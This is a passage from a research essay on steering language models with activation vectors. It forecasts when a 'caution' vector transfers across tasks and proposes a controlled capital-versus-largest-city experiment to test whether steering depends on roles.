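| New task, slightly weaker push | −2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| New task, caution much less likely at the start | −5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| New task, no push | −2 | 0 | none |

These numbers are made up. The estimate should work best for short answers because the first word of a long answer may reveal little about the rest, as Pinto's measurement of refusals in the agent setting suggests.

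People can rate how typical the new filler is of the role before anyone steers the model. If it is a poor fit, the steering should need to be stronger than b and k alone predict.

*Does the filler have a strong tie to another role?* If caution could attach to other roles in the new task, the edit may shift it to one of them. The researcher should list those roles and score each separately.

*Has the output format changed?* A vector can encode the format of its training answers, as the function vector for antonyms did when it produced French word fragments. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that style vectors may also capture task-specific aspects of a trait. Building the vector from several formats should reduce this risk.

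The procedure predicts no effect if the role is absent, and the full effect if the role is present and the push is similar. It predicts an effect at higher strength if the push is weaker, the starting point is lower or the fit is poor, and a changed meaning if there is a competing role.

When the answers are unclear, a short trial may help. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, trained a classifier on 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts. It used the activations at the first few steered tokens to predict whether the steering strength would turn out too low, about right or too high. It scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on concepts it had not seen. This method requires starting the intervention, but it takes much less compute than generating and judging whole answers.

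### Moving caution out of medicine

Suppose a researcher builds a caution vector from pairs of medical answers. In each pair, one answer advises checking with a doctor before changing a dose, and the other says to double it. The researcher then applies the vector to other tasks. The forecasts here are inferences, not experimental results.

| New task | Is there a role for caution? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
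| Financial advice | Yes, in choosing between safe and risky options | Full effect |
| Financial advice with an instruction to favour bold bets | Yes, but cautious answers start out unlikely | Effect at higher strength |
| A story about a reckless character | Yes, several | Changed meaning |
| Sorting a list of numbers | No | No effect on the order |

Financial advice is the easiest case, because the model is still advising someone and the answers have the same form. The vector might also encode medical content, in which case the model could tell investors to see a doctor. The researcher would need to define caution carefully, because doing nothing can be reckless in medicine. "Prefers the option with the smaller worst-case loss" would work as a definition in both subjects. The forecast fails if the medical vector needs, say, three times its usual strength to steer financial advice, while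 a vector built from financial advice works at normal strength.

The instruction to favour bold bets leaves the role in place but lowers the starting point, b. If b falls from −2 to −5 and the push, k, stays at 2, the midpoint rises from 1 to 2.5. Tan and colleagues found that conflicting instructions often weaken the push too, so the real increase could be larger.

In the story, caution could belong to the character, the narrator or a friend who warns him. A medical answer doesn't separate these roles, because the model both expresses caution and recommends the cautious option. The prompt makes the character reckless, so the edit would most likely make the narrator more anxious or the friend give more warnings. The character might even seem more reckless for ignoring the warnings. A judge who rated only how much caution the story contains would record a success, although the edit had not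 changed the character.

Sorting 7, 3 and 5 has one right answer, and finding it doesn't depend on caution, so the caution vector shouldn't change the order. The model might suggest that the user check the result, which would be a change in style. Strong steering might scramble the numbers, but a random vector of the same length should then scramble them too. The forecast fails if the caution vector changes the order in a consistent way that random vectors don't.

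### The missing experiment

None of the steering experiments so far varied the role and the category of the filler separately. An experiment with places could do this with little effort. It would use US states and countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that the questions "What is the capital?" and "What is the largest city?" always have different answers.

The researcher builds each edit from a pair of plain sentences. For example, the vector at "California" in "The capital of California is" minus the vector at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is" gives an edit from Texas to California. The test sentences start with a phrase that sets the category, as in "Among US states, the capital of Texas is". For edits built on the capital question, the right answers are:

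| Test question about Texas | California inserted (same category) | Australia inserted (different category) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (same role) | Sacramento | Canberra |
| Largest city (different role) | Los Angeles | Sydney |

The researcher also builds edits on the largest-city question and tests them on both questions, then repeats the whole design with sentences that begin "Among countries", where Australia fits well and California fits badly. Each place and each question appears in both matched and mismatched conditions, so the results can't simply reflect that California is easier to insert than Australia.

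Ten states and ten countries give 380 ordered pairs of old and new places. Two source questions and two test questions make 1,520 combinations, and testing each at eight strengths takes 12,160 runs. This is manageable for a small model because each run needs only a short answer.

The places should have names of similar frequency, and the model should answer both questions about each of them correctly without steering. The researcher should also match how strongly the model represents the old and new places before the edit, and how likely the new answers are. The match in answer likelihood will be imperfect, because "Among US states" makes Canberra less likely even before steering. The researcher can use the formula −b/k to estimate how much extra steering strength this difference alone should require.

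Every condition needs a full sweep of strengths, up to the point where the text breaks down, with separate estimates of the midpoint and the ceiling. The scoring should distinguish the right answer from the new place's answer to the source question, the new place's name and the original answer. Several controls would help:

- At least five random directions of the same length, tested at every strength.
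- An edit for a different place. Replacing Texas with Oregon should give Salem, not Sacramento.
- An edit from a sentence that asks nothing in particular, such as "Tell me about California".
- An edit in the wrong role. In "Texas is larger than Illinois. The capital of the smaller state is", replacing Texas with California should leave the answer as Springfield.

### What would count against roles?

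The next table gives the relative strength each account expects an edit to need. A value of 2 stands for any clear increase.

| Account | Same role, same category | Same role, different category | Different role, same category | Different role, different category | Wrong-role control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and category fit both matter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | unchanged |
| Smolensky's scheme, with overlapping roles | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | unchanged |
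| One plain code for each place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| Starting probability alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | unchanged |
| Carried answer | 1 | 1 | wrong city | wrong city | may change |
| General push | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | changes |

Gentner's theory predicts a loss of transfer when the role changes, and research on typical fillers predicts a loss when the category changes. The account in the first row combines both predictions. The 4 in that row depends on a guess that the two losses multiply. Starting probability produces the same loss across categories as poor fit, but that loss should disappear once the researcher corrects for starting probability.

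If edits worked equally well whichever question they came from, that would count against the role account and favour a plain code for each place. The model would still use the question to choose between Sacramento and Los Angeles, but a match between roles would not explain why some edits transfer more easily than others. The J-lens swaps of countries already provide some evidence for a plain code.

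A changed answer in the wrong-role control would be a worse result. If replacing Texas made the model name Sacramento as the capital of the smaller state, and random edits of the same size did not, the edit's effect would not depend on roles at all.

The account could also fit the results afterwards without being able to predict them. To test this, the researcher should record a predicted midpoint for every condition before the sweep, then compare the prediction errors with those of two simple forecasts. One assumes that every edit needs the same strength as in its original sentence, and the other uses only the starting probability. If knowing the roles doesn't reduce the error, it isn't much use for forecasting.
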